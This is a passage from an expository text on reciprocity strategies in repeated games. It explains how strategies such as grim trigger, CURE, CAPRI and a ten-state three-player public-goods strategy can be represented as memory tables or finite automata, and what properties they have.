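1. Bob defects alone (cd), and m rounds of mutual defection follow. Bob is at fault after the first round, and the table of states above shows that dd leaves this unchanged. Alice should therefore defect next.
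2. Alice defects alone (dc), and m rounds of mutual defection follow. This time she is at fault throughout, so she should cooperate next.

The last m rounds are the same in both histories, so for any m, a table must give the same action for both and is wrong in one of them. Boerlijst and colleagues make the same point with a run in which the players take turns defecting. Only the player who began the run has been defecting without justification, and if the run began before the table's window, the table has no record of who that was.

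The practical loss is smaller than the proof might suggest. A player at fault is supposed to cooperate, so the second history requires Alice to make a mistake in every round. The alternating run requires one every other round, the minimum for any such history. A well-chosen ten-round table will therefore prescribe the wrong action only if the player has made mistakes in at least five of those rounds.

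No finite table can copy certain other machines, even when the players make no mistakes. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, describes a player who punishes a defection in the first round for ever but forgives any later defection as soon as the co-player cooperates again. Suppose the co-player defects for a long time and then cooperates once. Whether the player now forgives depends on what the co-player did in the first round, which may be arbitrarily far back. Ben-Porath counts three states, but the machine needs four if each state has one action attached to it: the opening, cooperation, temporary punishment and permanent punishment.

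A strategy can be written as a table of the last L rounds if and only if every sequence of L rounds brings its machine to the same state, whichever state it was in before. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, take this test from earlier work by Mailath and Morris. Their version compares only states that the machine can reach in the same round, because they let strategies depend on the date. A history table does not record the date, so here the condition must hold for all states that play can reach. In a minimal machine, the test amounts to following the same sequence of profiles from each pair of states. If some pair can go round a loop without reaching the same state, no finite table can reproduce the strategy. In contrite tit for tat, dd is such a loop for "co-player at fault" and "player at fault". In the six-state machine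 for TFT-ATFT, every pair reaches the same state within two rounds.

### Grim trigger in both forms

Grim trigger cooperates until the co-player defects and then defects for ever. Ben-Porath represents it as a two-state machine that reads only the co-player's action. The machine starts in a cooperating state and moves permanently to a punishing state after the co-player's first defection.

Boerlijst and colleagues give grim trigger as a one-round table, which prescribes c after cc and d after everything else. They add that a player who uses it never returns to cooperation once someone has defected. That is true as long as nobody makes a mistake, and until then the one-round table and the automaton produce the same play. The table below compares the next action under each.

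| Last round | One-round table | Machine that was cooperating | Machine that was punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc | c | c | **d** |
| cd | d | d | d |
| dc | d | **c** | d |
| dd | d | d | d |

The machine departs from the table in the two bold entries, and the player gets to each of them by a mistake.

The first mistake is an accidental defection from mutual cooperation, which produces dc. A player who follows the table keeps defecting, while one who follows the machine cooperates again because the co-player did not defect. If the co-player is an unconditional cooperator, the player who follows the table exploits them for a long time after one mistake, while the player who follows the machine does so for only one round. If the co-player also uses grim trigger, cooperation ends either way. The table and the machine respond identically to this mistake if the machine reads the full action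 profile and moves to the punishing state after anything but cc.

The second mistake is an accidental cooperation during punishment. Suppose Bob defected once and has cooperated ever since, while Alice has been defecting to punish him. If she cooperates by accident, that round's profile is cc. The one-round table then prescribes c, so cooperation resumes, but the machine is still in its punishing state and prescribes d.

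No finite table can copy grim trigger, even if it records both players' moves. After m rounds of cc, grim trigger cooperates if nobody defected before them and defects if somebody did, but a table covering m rounds can't tell the two cases apart. The best the table can do is cooperate only after m rounds of cc in a row, so a punishing player stops punishing only after mistakenly cooperating m times in a row.

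For two players who both use grim trigger, the difference hardly affects payoffs. With the one-round table, either player's mistake ends cooperation, and both have to make a mistake in the same round to restart it. If the error rate is e, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation is exactly e/2, or 0.5 per cent when e is 1 per cent. With the machines, cooperation never restarts, and after it ends both players cooperate only in isolated rounds when both make a mistake.

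### What a state can keep

Ben-Porath explains the difference in terms of information. Tables and machines both limit how much of the past a player can use, but a table always keeps the most recent rounds, whereas the designer of a machine chooses what it keeps. A machine's state can record a conclusion such as "Bob is at fault" or "somebody once defected" for as long as the game lasts, without the player having to remember the rounds that led to it. A table stores only the evidence for such a conclusion, which drops out after m rounds.

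Boerlijst and colleagues also describe Prudent Pavlov, a strategy whose labels need not last so long. It labels its player's own defections as one of two kinds and resumes cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection. Despite its labels, it plays like a known memory-two strategy. Unlike contrite tit for tat, it also recovers from misperceptions. Lasting labels are risky when players may see different things, and Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, show that bounded recall always makes coordination possible when the players' records are almost the same.

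### Strategies that count

Finite machines can't follow majority rules, because the count these rules require can grow without limit. HardMajority, one of the strategies in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024), defects in the first round and in every later round unless the co-player has cooperated more often than defected. If the co-player starts with n defections, they must then cooperate n + 1 times before HardMajority cooperates, so each value of n needs its own state.

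Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, studied a more forgiving counting strategy, which they call CURE. The player subtracts their own defections so far from the co-player's and cooperates as long as the difference is at most a tolerance Δ. With Δ = 1, Alice cooperates when Bob has defected one more time than she has, and defects when he has defected two more times.

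CURE needs infinitely many states only if the player can make mistakes. Without mistakes, the difference starts at 0 and never goes above Δ + 1, because at that point the player defects too. A machine with Δ + 2 states is then enough, and with Δ = 0 it is ordinary tit for tat. With mistakes, accidental defections against a cooperating co-player can push the difference down without limit, and accidental cooperations against a defecting one can push it up without limit. The full strategy therefore needs a state for every integer, although the player has to remember only the current difference.

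With the usual payoffs, a player who defects alone gains five points on the other, so the co-player's lead in total payoff is always five times the difference in defections. Without errors, Bob can never be more than 10 points ahead of Alice if her tolerance is 1, and that lead is negligible per round in a long game. Li and colleagues prove that even with errors, a CURE player and a co-player earn the same on average in the long run, whatever the co-player does. The strategy is therefore defensible and can't be distinguishing. It is also efficient. According to their formula, two CURE players with Δ = 1 cooperate in 98.7 per cent of rounds at an error rate of 1 per cent, out of a possible 99. At an error rate of 10 per cent they cooperate in 87.2 per cent, out of a possible 90. Two tit for tat players cooperate in 50 per cent of rounds at both error rates.

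Li and colleagues simulated populations in which 0.1 per cent of players used CURE and the rest all used one of nine other strategies. CURE spread against six of the nine, including unconditional defection, tit for tat and contrite tit for tat. Against win-stay, lose-shift, it needed a starting share of about 49 per cent at the lowest error rate. It failed to spread among unconditional cooperators, who never punish an accident and so do slightly better against CURE players than CURE players do against each other.

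CURE's success against contrite tit for tat is compatible with Sugden's result that no other strategy can invade a population of contrite players if mistakes are rare. Sugden assumes that the game may end after any round, so an early concession lowers a player's expected payoff. Li and colleagues let pairs play for ten million rounds, so the concessions that CURE makes at the start have a negligible effect on its average payoff.

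They also let CURE compete with 14,641 memory-one strategies, including random ones. CURE took over most of the population when the payoff for mutual cooperation was below 3.625. Generous versions of tit for tat did best in a narrow band above that, and win-stay, lose-shift did best from 3.675 upwards. In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report similar success for CORE against memory-one and memory-two strategies. CORE counts the rounds in which both players acted consistently and cooperates once the count passes a threshold.

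Li and colleagues then had 172 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In games without errors, CURE predicted their choices no better than seven strategies with short memories, among them grim trigger and TFT-ATFT. When the experimenters reversed 10 per cent of decisions at random, only CURE matched all 20 choices of a substantial number of players. However, the screen showed participants how often each player had cooperated so far, which made counting much easier than in ordinary life and may have encouraged people to do it.

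## CAPRI: a strategy found among 2^64 tables

Yi and colleagues could test every two-round table, but there are 2^64 three-round tables, and checking a billion a second would take a computer nearly 600 years. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, nevertheless used a supercomputer to find all the three-round tables that meet the same requirements, which number in the trillions. They picked out one strategy, CAPRI, because they could state it in five short rules.

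### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

Much recent work on repeated games sorts strategies by the limits they put on the co-player's payoff. If Alice uses a *partner* strategy, she and another player using it cooperate fully, and her co-player Bob can never earn more against her than the payoff for mutual cooperation, so he does best by cooperating. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines partners a little differently, as strategies that never defect first and can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. If Alice uses a *rival* strategy, also called defensible, Bob never earns more than she does.

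Tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional defection are rivals. Tit for two tats is efficient but not a partner, because a co-player can exploit it. A *friendly rival* is both a partner and a rival, and any strategy that is efficient and defensible is one. Being both is difficult because Alice has to forgive Bob's accidental defections and punish his deliberate ones, and she can't tell them apart.

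Among the two-round tables, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible. If the two properties were unrelated, about 250 tables would have both. Only eight do, and four of those, TFT-ATFT and its three close relatives, are also distinguishing. Among the three-round tables, Murase and Baek found 7,018,265,885,034 friendly rivals, of which 4,261,844,305,281 are also distinguishing. Friendly rivals are still a smaller share of the three-round tables, at one in 2.6 million, compared with one in 8,192 of the two-round tables.

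### Testing a table without opponents

An evolutionary simulation of all these strategies would need the payoff for each of about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs, but Murase and Baek's criteria can be checked one table at a time.

A graph with one point for each of the 64 possible three-round histories shows whether a table is defensible. The table fixes Alice's next action, so two arrows leave each point, one for each action Bob could take, and each leads to the resulting history. Bob gains five points on Alice in a round of cd and loses five in a round of dc, while cc and dd leave the gap unchanged. Since the graph is finite, any endless sequence of play is made up of loops, apart from a short stretch at the start. Alice's strategy is therefore defensible if and only if no loop contains more rounds of cd than of dc. This test covers every strategy Bob could use, including those that depend on the whole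 history of the game.

A loop passes through only some of the points, so one losing loop rules out every table with the same entries there. Three entries are fixed by considering a Bob who always defects. Any loop in which Alice sometimes cooperates against him is a losing one, so she must end up defecting for good. That requires d in row ddd,ddd (her own last three actions, then Bob's, oldest first). She can enter that row from another only by defecting in cdd,ddd, so that entry must also be d. The entry for ccc,ddd must be d too, because a c there would keep her cooperating for ever. Apart from these three and the c in row ccc,ccc, the successful tables have no entry in common.

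In the efficiency test, both players use the same table. Without mistakes, each history has only one successor, so play eventually enters a loop and stays there. Mistakes move the players between loops. If it takes more mistakes to leave mutual cooperation than to return to it from anywhere else, the players cooperate nearly all the time as mistakes become rare.

Murase and Baek found 839 different ways in which pairs of successful strategies recover from a single mistake. The shortest is also the most common, used by 21.3 per cent of the strategies. The player who made the mistake cooperates while the other defects once, and then both cooperate. TFT-ATFT's path, which includes a round of mutual defection, is used by 10.3 per cent. The three-round list shows that not all friendly rivals are variants of tit for tat, though Yi and colleagues had speculated that they might be.

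### Five rules and 64 rows

CAPRI uses the shortest path. Its name comes from its rules:

1. *Cooperate* if both players have been cooperating.
2. *Accept* punishment after defecting by mistake from mutual cooperation, by continuing to cooperate.
3. *Punish* a co-player who defects from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. *Recover* cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
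5. Defect *in* all other cases.

In the full table, the player's own last three actions are on the left and the co-player's are along the top. The numbers in brackets show which rule each entry comes from. Blank cells are d, by rule 5.

| Own last three | ccc | ccd | cdc | cdd | dcc | dcd | ddc | ddd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ccc** | **c** (1) | d (3) | | | **c** (2, 4) | | | |
| **ccd** | **c** (2) | | **c** (3) | | | | | |
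| **cdc** | | **c** (2) | | | **c** (3) | | | |
| **cdd** | | | | | | | | |
| **dcc** | **c** (3, 4) | | **c** (2) | | **c** (4) | | **c** (4) | |
| **dcd** | | | | | | | | |
| **ddc** | | | | | **c** (4) | | **c** (4) | **c** (4) |
| **ddd** | | | | | | | **c** (4) | |

Only 14 of the 64 entries are c.

CAPRI needs to remember three rounds to tell a punishment from a second attack. If Alice remembered only two, she would have to cooperate both after punishing Bob (row cd,dc) and after being punished herself (row dc,cd) to recover from mistakes. Bob could then defect, take his punishment, and defect again while Alice was forgiving him. Her row would now be dc,cd, the same as if she had defected by mistake and he had punished her, so she would cooperate. By repeating this sequence, Bob could defect against a cooperating Alice in two rounds for each round in which she punished him. With three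 rounds, the row after Bob's second attack is cdc,dcd, where she defects, and the row after her own mistake and his punishment is cdc,ccd, where she cooperates.

### Seven states

The merging procedure used for TFT-ATFT also works here. The first pass splits the 14 cooperating rows into groups of 13 and 1, and the 50 defecting rows into groups of 8 and 42. The second pass produces seven groups, and the third changes nothing. The states are numbered as before.

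| State | Rows | Action | Next if co-player plays c | Next if co-player plays d | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | c | 0 | 1 | Both cooperating |
| 1 | 4 | d | 10 | 9 | Co-player has just broken cooperation |
| 2 | 30 | d | 2 | 9 | Cooperation has broken down |
| 8 | 1 | c | 2 | 10 | Player has just defected by mistake |
| 9 | 12 | d | 2 | 27 | One round of mutual defection |
| 10 | 4 | c | 0 | 2 | One cooperative round away from peace |
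| 27 | 4 | d | 10 | 27 | Two or more rounds of mutual defection |

No arrow in this table leads to state 8. The player gets there only by accidentally defecting in state 0, a transition that Murase and Baek draw as a dashed arrow in their diagram.

The graph of histories has 64 points and 128 arrows, but the machine has few enough loops to list them all:

| States in the loop | Profiles (player first) | Rounds of cd | Rounds of dc |
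|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cc | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | dd | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | dc | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 9 | dd, dc | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 10 | cd, dc, cc | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 9, 27, 10 | cd, dd, dd, dc, cc | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 2, 9, 27 | cd, dd, dd, dc | 1 | 1 |

No cycle in the diagram has more rounds of cd than of dc, so CAPRI is defensible. A co-player can exploit the player only in states that prescribe c, and after a defection the only way back to one of these is a round of dc that leads to state 10. The co-player therefore has to cooperate while the player defects before it can exploit the player again. Against a player who starts in state 0 and makes no mistakes, the co-player can never be more than five points ahead.

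Recovery from a mistake takes two rounds. Suppose both players use CAPRI and Alice slips:

| Round | Profile (Alice first) | Alice's state afterwards | Bob's state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mistake) | dc | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | cd | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | cc | 0 | 0 |

Each earns 5 points over the first two rounds instead of 6, the same small loss as with contrite tit for tat. The players leave mutual defection even faster. When both are in state 27 and Alice cooperates by accident, Bob moves to state 10. Alice's row becomes ddc,ddd, which also belongs to state 10, and both cooperate from then on. Only Alice loses points in the round of the accident, earning 0 while Bob earns 5.

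The loop at state 2 makes the strategy distinguishing. After a mistake, Alice expects Bob to punish her. If he cooperates unconditionally, he doesn't, and the resulting round of cc takes her from state 8 to state 2, where she defects for as long as he cooperates. A single mistake by either player doesn't end this; it takes at least two close together. As mistakes become rare, her average payoff therefore approaches 5 and his 0. TFT-ATFT gains less, because it stops exploiting at the next mistake.

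### One strategy in three forms

The verbal rules are the easiest to remember but leave some cases open. If both players defect by mistake in the same round, rule 2 suggests that Alice cooperate and rule 3 suggests that she defect. The table prescribes d in this case (row ccd,ccd). Later in 2020, Murase and Baek extended the strategy to any number of players in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, describing it with the same five rules. For two players, that version prescribes c in row ccd,ccd. It also starts to exploit an unconditional cooperator only after two accidental defections in a row, whereas CAPRI does so after one. Murase and Baek note that the rules can be implemented in several ways.

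State 10 of the automaton contains one row from rule 2, one from rule 3 and two from rule 4, so accepting, forgiving and recovering all end with the same step. Alice cooperates once more, and if her co-player does too, mutual cooperation is restored. States 2, 9 and 27, which fall under the rule "In all other cases, defect", count consecutive rounds of mutual defection. Alice responds to an offer of peace only after at least two such rounds.

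The seven-state machine does not cover mistakes that come close together, but the table does. Row ccd,ccc, in which Alice accepts punishment, requires two rounds of mutual cooperation before her mistake. Both players end up defecting if either makes another mistake in the three rounds after the first, or if both make a mistake in the same round. With an error rate of e, cooperation therefore breaks down with a probability of about 2e × 6e + e² = 13e² per round. The next mistake by either player, which has a probability of about 2e per round, restores it. The players thus spend about 13e²/2e = 6.5e of their time in mutual defection, or 0.65 per cent when e is 0.1 per cent. This share approaches zero as e does, so CAPRI is efficient. A machine that includes every transition caused by the player's own mistakes needs 14 states, compared with six for TFT-ATFT.

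### How CAPRI fares against other strategies

CAPRI resembles grim trigger more than tit for tat, because a player using it defects whenever play departs from the few patterns its rules allow. Murase and Baek tested it against randomly chosen strategies that cooperate with a set probability after each three-round history. CAPRI earned strictly more than most of these opponents, whereas TFT-ATFT mostly earned about the same as its opponent.

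Strictness lowers Alice's payoff against co-players who would have cooperated. Suppose an ordinary tit for tat player defects by accident. Alice punishes once and is ready to make peace, but the tit for tat player copies her punishment. She reads this as a second attack and goes to state 2, and mutual defection follows. Only an accidental cooperation by Alice ends it, because the tit for tat player, after cooperating by accident, goes back to copying her defection in the next round. Mutual cooperation therefore lasts until the tit for tat player slips, and mutual defection lasts until Alice does. The two players average 2, less than the 2.25 that a pair of tit for tat players get.

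A tournament adds up a strategy's scores against many such opponents. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving code of the 1980 entries 25,000 times, and tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. Successful entries tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive. The study used the Axelrod-Python library, which includes code for CAPRI and for "Grudger" strategies that never forgive a defection.

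Murase and Baek tested CAPRI in an evolutionary simulation. In each step, one randomly chosen player may copy another's strategy, and is more likely to if the other has a higher payoff. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the co-player a benefit b. By default, b was 3, the population had 50 members and the error rate was 0.1 per cent. The competitors were memory-one strategies, and CAPRI was introduced with a probability of 1 per cent. Partners usually do well when the population and the benefit are large, and rivals when they are small. CAPRI outperformed the memory-one strategies across a wide range of conditions.

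A theorem explains part of this success. In a population of N players, a single newcomer whose strategy is as good as everyone else's has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. Against a population of friendly rivals, no newcomer has a better chance, whatever the size of the population or the benefit of cooperation. The researchers checked this for the two-player case of their general version by testing a billion random three-round strategies in a population of ten, and none had more than a 1/N chance of taking over.

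The theorem still allows a population to change by chance. When the general version competed with the 16 memory-one strategies, win-stay, lose-shift became common at high benefits even though it earns less than the general version in direct play. It spread with the help of a third strategy, which cooperates except after mutual defection. The third strategy ties with the general version and so can replace it by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift can then invade. CAPRI itself doesn't allow this, because it exploits the third strategy after one unpunished mistake. With the usual payoffs and rare mistakes, CAPRI averages 3.4 and the third strategy 1.4.

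These simulations put a friendly rival into the population, so they don't show whether evolution would find one unaided. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) drew new strategies from the full set of three-round tables, deliberately sampling simple ones more often. Where everyone played everyone else, only about one player in a thousand was a friendly rival, because being just a partner or just a rival was usually good enough. At a benefit of 1.5, long memory did little to help cooperation.

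The result changed when the researchers divided the population into 1,000 pairs whose members played only each other but sometimes copied outsiders. To spread, a strategy now had to earn enough that players in other pairs copied it, and then avoid losing to the copier's partner. With memory-one strategies, win-stay, lose-shift kept spreading to new pairs and losing to unconditional defectors inside them, so cooperation stayed at an intermediate level. With three-round tables, friendly rivals took over and nearly everyone cooperated, even when the benefit of cooperation was low. The error rate was one in a million, which suits strategies that break down when two mistakes occur close together.

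*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) still calls it unclear whether evolution would find long-memory strategies that sustain cooperation when its benefit is small, because there are too many three-round strategies to explore systematically. The grouped simulations suggest that it can if new strategies keep arriving. Murase and Baek found that frequent newcomers protect friendly rivals such as CAPRI. Softer strategies can replace friendly rivals by chance, but many newcomers are rivals that drive those softer strategies out. When newcomers were rare, softer strategies did replace friendly rivals, and defectors then began to spread. Another friendly rival took a long time to appear because so few tables qualify as one.

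## A three-player strategy: 512 rows and ten states

In a three-player game, if Bob defects and Charlie defects in the next round, Alice can't tell from the action alone whether Charlie is punishing Bob or joining him. In *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, Murase and Baek (2018) found strategies that handle this case and meet the same three requirements as TFT-ATFT. Each strategy is a table of 512 rows. In their later paper on automata, Murase and Baek reduced the simplest of them to ten states and named most of the states, using names such as trust, despair and apology.

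### The public-goods game

In the three-person public-goods game, each player has one token in every round and either puts it into a common pool (c) or keeps it (d). The pool grows by a factor ρ, which lies between 1 and 3, and all three players then share it equally, whether or not they contributed. Alice's payoffs are:

| | Both co-players contribute | One contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
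| **Alice plays c** | ρ | 2ρ/3 | ρ/3 |
| **Alice plays d** | 1 + 2ρ/3 | 1 + ρ/3 | 1 |

A contributed token returns only ρ/3 to its owner, so a player always earns more in a single round by keeping it. But the group gets ρ for each contributed token. With ρ = 2, each player earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

The pool pays everyone the same, so two players' payoffs in a round differ only if one kept a token and the other didn't. Over any stretch of play, Bob's lead over Alice in tokens is therefore the number of times he defected minus the number of times she did.

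### Why two rounds of memory are not enough

Using TFT-ATFT with the two co-players treated as a single opponent fails because of what Murase and Baek call the "observer" effect. If Bob defects by mistake, Alice and Charlie both punish him, and each then sees the other defecting. The strategy keeps each of them from returning to c while anyone else is defecting, so cooperation doesn't recover.

A two-round table for three players has 64 rows. Alice has no reason to treat Bob and Charlie differently, which leaves 40 independent entries and 2^40 tables, or about 1.1 trillion. Murase and Baek began with the 16 entries that matter when one co-player always defects. Only 48 of the 65,536 ways to fill them were safe, which left about 805 million tables, few enough for a supercomputer to check. The search found 3,483,008 defensible tables, none of them efficient.

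Cooperation is hard to restart among three players. Suppose all three are defecting and Charlie cooperates by accident. Alice still sees Bob defecting and Bob still sees Alice defecting, so either of them might be facing an unconditional defector, and neither can safely respond. Cooperation can return only if two players cooperate by accident in the same round, which has a probability proportional to e², where e is the error rate. For the players to cooperate nearly all the time, cooperation must break down less often than it returns. It therefore has to survive any two mistakes, including two in a row by the same player.

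Murase and Baek prove that no defensible two-round table can do this. Suppose Alice's table did repair two consecutive mistakes of her own. Bob and Charlie could then exploit her as follows:

1. They defect together while she cooperates, and go on defecting until she defects too.
2. They return to cooperation while she is still defecting, so that the round looks as if she had just defected by mistake.
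3. They act as her co-players would act if they were repairing that mistake. After two rounds, her record contains nothing else, so she plays her part and everyone cooperates again.

Bob and Charlie keep what they gained in the first step and can repeat the trick for ever. If Alice remembers a third round, she can see that the sequence started from mutual defection, and she can keep defecting. By the same argument, a table for n players has to cover at least n rounds.

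Three players and three rounds give nine past actions, so a table needs 2^9 = 512 rows. Even if Bob and Charlie are interchangeable, there are 2^288 possible tables, about 5 × 10^86, which is too many to search in full. Murase and Baek started from the two-round tables that came closest and extended them.

### A partly successful strategy with six states

Among the defensible two-round tables, 544 keep three users in full cooperation for about an eighth of the time, and the rest hardly ever do. Of these 544, 256 are also distinguishing, and Murase and Baek call these 256 partially successful. Merging equivalent rows reduces each from 64 rows to between 6 and 8 states, or between 11 and 15 if the machine also covers the player's own mistakes.

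The published entries give the following machine for one of the smallest, with Alice as the player. As before, each state has the number of its first row in binary order.

| State | Action | Neither co-player defects | Only Bob defects | Only Charlie defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full trust) | c | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 (distrust of Bob) | d | 18 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 (distrust of Charlie) | d | 18 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
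| 5 (despair) | d | 18 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 16 (apology) | c | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 (provocation) | d | 16 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Alice starts in state 0 and cooperates. If Bob defects, she moves to state 4 and defects. If Bob then cooperates while Charlie defects, she returns to state 0, because this is the pattern when two players punish a third. This transition solves the observer problem, since Alice doesn't hold Charlie's defection against him. If all three defect, she moves to state 5. If just one co-player cooperates while she is there, she moves to the state in which she distrusts only the one who defected.

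She reaches state 16 when she defects by mistake from full cooperation. She then cooperates, and if at least one co-player defects, she returns to state 0. If neither does, she moves to state 18 and defects on purpose. If neither co-player defects in that round either, she goes back to state 16. Against two unconditional cooperators, she alternates between d and c and gains one token on each of them every second round, which makes the strategy distinguishing.

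You can check that the strategy is defensible by counting tokens along the arrows. If Alice starts in state 0 and makes no mistakes, neither co-player can ever get more than one token ahead of her, even if they work together.

The strategy is only partly efficient because two mistakes close together can end cooperation. Suppose Bob slips twice in a row. Alice and Charlie go from distrust to despair, Bob's own row also prescribes d, and all three keep defecting. A second mistake by any player has the same effect if it comes in the same round as the first or in either of the next two. The probability of a breakdown is therefore about 3e² + 3e × 6e = 21e² per round. Cooperation returns when two players cooperate by accident in the same round, with probability 3e². The players thus cooperate 3/(3 + 21) = 1/8 of the time, as the search found.

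### Ten states

To get from these tables to fully successful ones, Murase and Baek copied each 64-row table into a 512-row one, with the oldest round ignored, and then set 15 rows to c. Most of these rows matter only after the player's own mistakes. All 256 of the resulting tables are efficient, defensible and distinguishing. They reduce to between 10 and 14 states, or between 20 and 31 if the machine keeps the transitions that errors cause. In the simplest, the arrows are:

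| State | Action | Neither co-player defects | Only Bob defects | Only Charlie defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full trust) | c | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 8 (distrust of Bob) | d | 66 | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| 76 (distrust of Bob) | d | 66 | 76 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 (distrust of Charlie) | d | 66 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| 67 (distrust of Charlie) | d | 66 | 0 | 67 | 9 |
| 9 (despair) | d | 66 | 76 | 67 | 9 |
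| 64 (apology) | c | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 66 (provocation) | d | 64 | 76 | 67 | 9 |
| 72 (slipped together with Bob) | c | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 65 (slipped together with Charlie) | c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Full trust, despair, apology and provocation work as they did in the smaller machine. Distrust of each co-player now takes two states instead of one. States 8 and 76 differ in a single arrow. After a round in which everyone defects, Alice moves from 8 to 76, but from 76 to 9. Bob therefore gets a second chance to make up for his defection before she gives up on him. States 1 and 67 work the same way for Charlie.

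States 72 and 65 are new, and no arrow leads to either. Alice enters one of them only when she and a co-player defect by mistake in the same round. Each differs from state 0 in one arrow. When Charlie alone defects, Alice distrusts him if she is in state 0 but accepts the defection if she is in state 72, because Charlie was the victim and is entitled to punish.

The strategy is still defensible, and a co-player can still lead by at most one token. Alice also exploits unconditional cooperators as before, by alternating between states 64 and 66. When mistakes are rare, she spends about two thirds of the time in this loop and gains an average of a third of a token per round on each cooperator.

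### Recovering from one mistake and from two

The next table shows what happens if all three players use the strategy and start in state 0. Profiles and states are in the order Alice, Bob, Charlie. Each player counts the co-players in a fixed circular order, so Charlie distrusts Bob in state 1 and Alice in state 8, while Bob distrusts Alice in state 1.

| Mistakes | Profiles, round by round | States after each round | Tokens kept |
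|---|---|---|---|
| Bob defects | cdc, dcd | (8, 64, 1), (0, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bob defects twice in a row | cdc, ddd, dcd | (8, 64, 1), (76, 64, 67), (0, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 2 |
| Bob defects, then Charlie fails to punish him | cdc, dcc, dcc, cdd | (8, 64, 1), (66, 0, 0), (64, 1, 8), (0, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 1 |
| Bob and Charlie defect together | cdd, dcc, dcc, cdd | (9, 72, 65), (66, 0, 0), (64, 1, 8), (0, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 2 |

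After Bob defects once by mistake, he cooperates while the other two defect, and then everyone returns to full trust. Each player has kept one token, so nobody ends up ahead, and each has lost ρ − 1 compared with steady cooperation.

If Bob slips again during the recovery, the profile is ddd. Alice and Charlie move to their second state of distrust, Bob stays in state 64, and the recovery happens in round 3 instead of round 2. The six-state machine has no second state of distrust, so the same second slip leads to mutual defection.

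In the third case, Charlie should have punished Bob but cooperates by accident. Alice has defected and both her co-players have let her, so she suspects they might cooperate unconditionally. She defects again to find out. Bob and Charlie, both in state 0, react by distrusting her, so she cooperates while they defect, and cooperation returns after the fourth round. Charlie ends up a token behind the others. The strategy guarantees only that a co-player can't repeatedly gain on its user, who can still lose a token through their own mistakes.

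The fourth case follows the same sequence from the second round on. Bob and Charlie are in states 72 and 65 and cooperate, Alice tests them, and they punish her. In both cases, provocation adds two rounds to the recovery, but without it the strategy could not exploit unconditional cooperators.

These are all the cases, apart from swapping the players' names. Recovery from one mistake takes one more round, so a second mistake must come in the same round as the first, in the recovery round, or after everyone is back in state 0. In the last case it should count as a new first mistake, but a short table doesn't guarantee this. In the partly successful strategies, a mistake immediately after a recovery leads to mutual defection. Three of the 15 changed rows address this by having the player who made the mistake apologise.

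The ten-state table omits several steps in these paths. Bob's move from state 0 to state 64, for example, follows his own mistake, and the table leaves out such transitions, as the four-state machine for TFT-ATFT did. Adding an arrow for every mistake wouldn't work, because state 0 contains rows that call for different responses to the same mistake. After a long run of cooperation, an accidental defection by Alice leads to state 64. But suppose she defects by mistake, apologises, and only Bob punishes her. She is back in state 0, but if she immediately makes another mistake and the others cooperate, her row is dcd,cdc,ccc. That row prescribes d, so this mistake leads to provocation instead of apology. State 0 has to be split to distinguish these cases, which is why the complete machines need at least 20 states.

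### Do the names fit?

Murase and Baek describe the states as the player's internal judgements of the situation. The machine contains only actions and arrows, and the names are an interpretation of them. One way to test a name is to ask which arrows it explains and whether another interpretation explains them just as well. The main alternative here is bookkeeping, in which a state records who still owes whom a token.

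"Nobody owes anything" describes state 0 better than *full trust*. Both labels fit the obvious transition, in which Alice keeps cooperating as long as everybody else does. But she also enters state 0 from state 64 when her co-players defect against her, which is an odd time for her to start trusting them.

The label *distrust* has good support, since Alice defects after Bob's defection and stops once he has cooperated against two defectors. The bookkeeping version, that Bob owes a token, explains the same arrows. It also explains why Alice moves from despair to distrust of Bob when Charlie alone cooperates, because Charlie has then handed over his token. It doesn't explain the arrow from 76 to 9, where a second round of mutual defection makes Alice demand a token from Charlie as well, though he owes none. Lost patience fits that arrow better. Neither interpretation explains why Alice moves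 to state 66 and defects again if Bob and Charlie both cooperate while she distrusts Bob, since he has done what she wanted.

*Despair* is the weakest name, because Alice leaves state 9 as soon as anyone cooperates. If Charlie cooperates once while Bob defects, and Bob then cooperates once while Charlie defects, she is back in full trust after two rounds. "Both of them owe a token" describes the state much better. *Despair* does fit when three users of the strategy are all in state 9, because they defect until at least two of them cooperate by accident.

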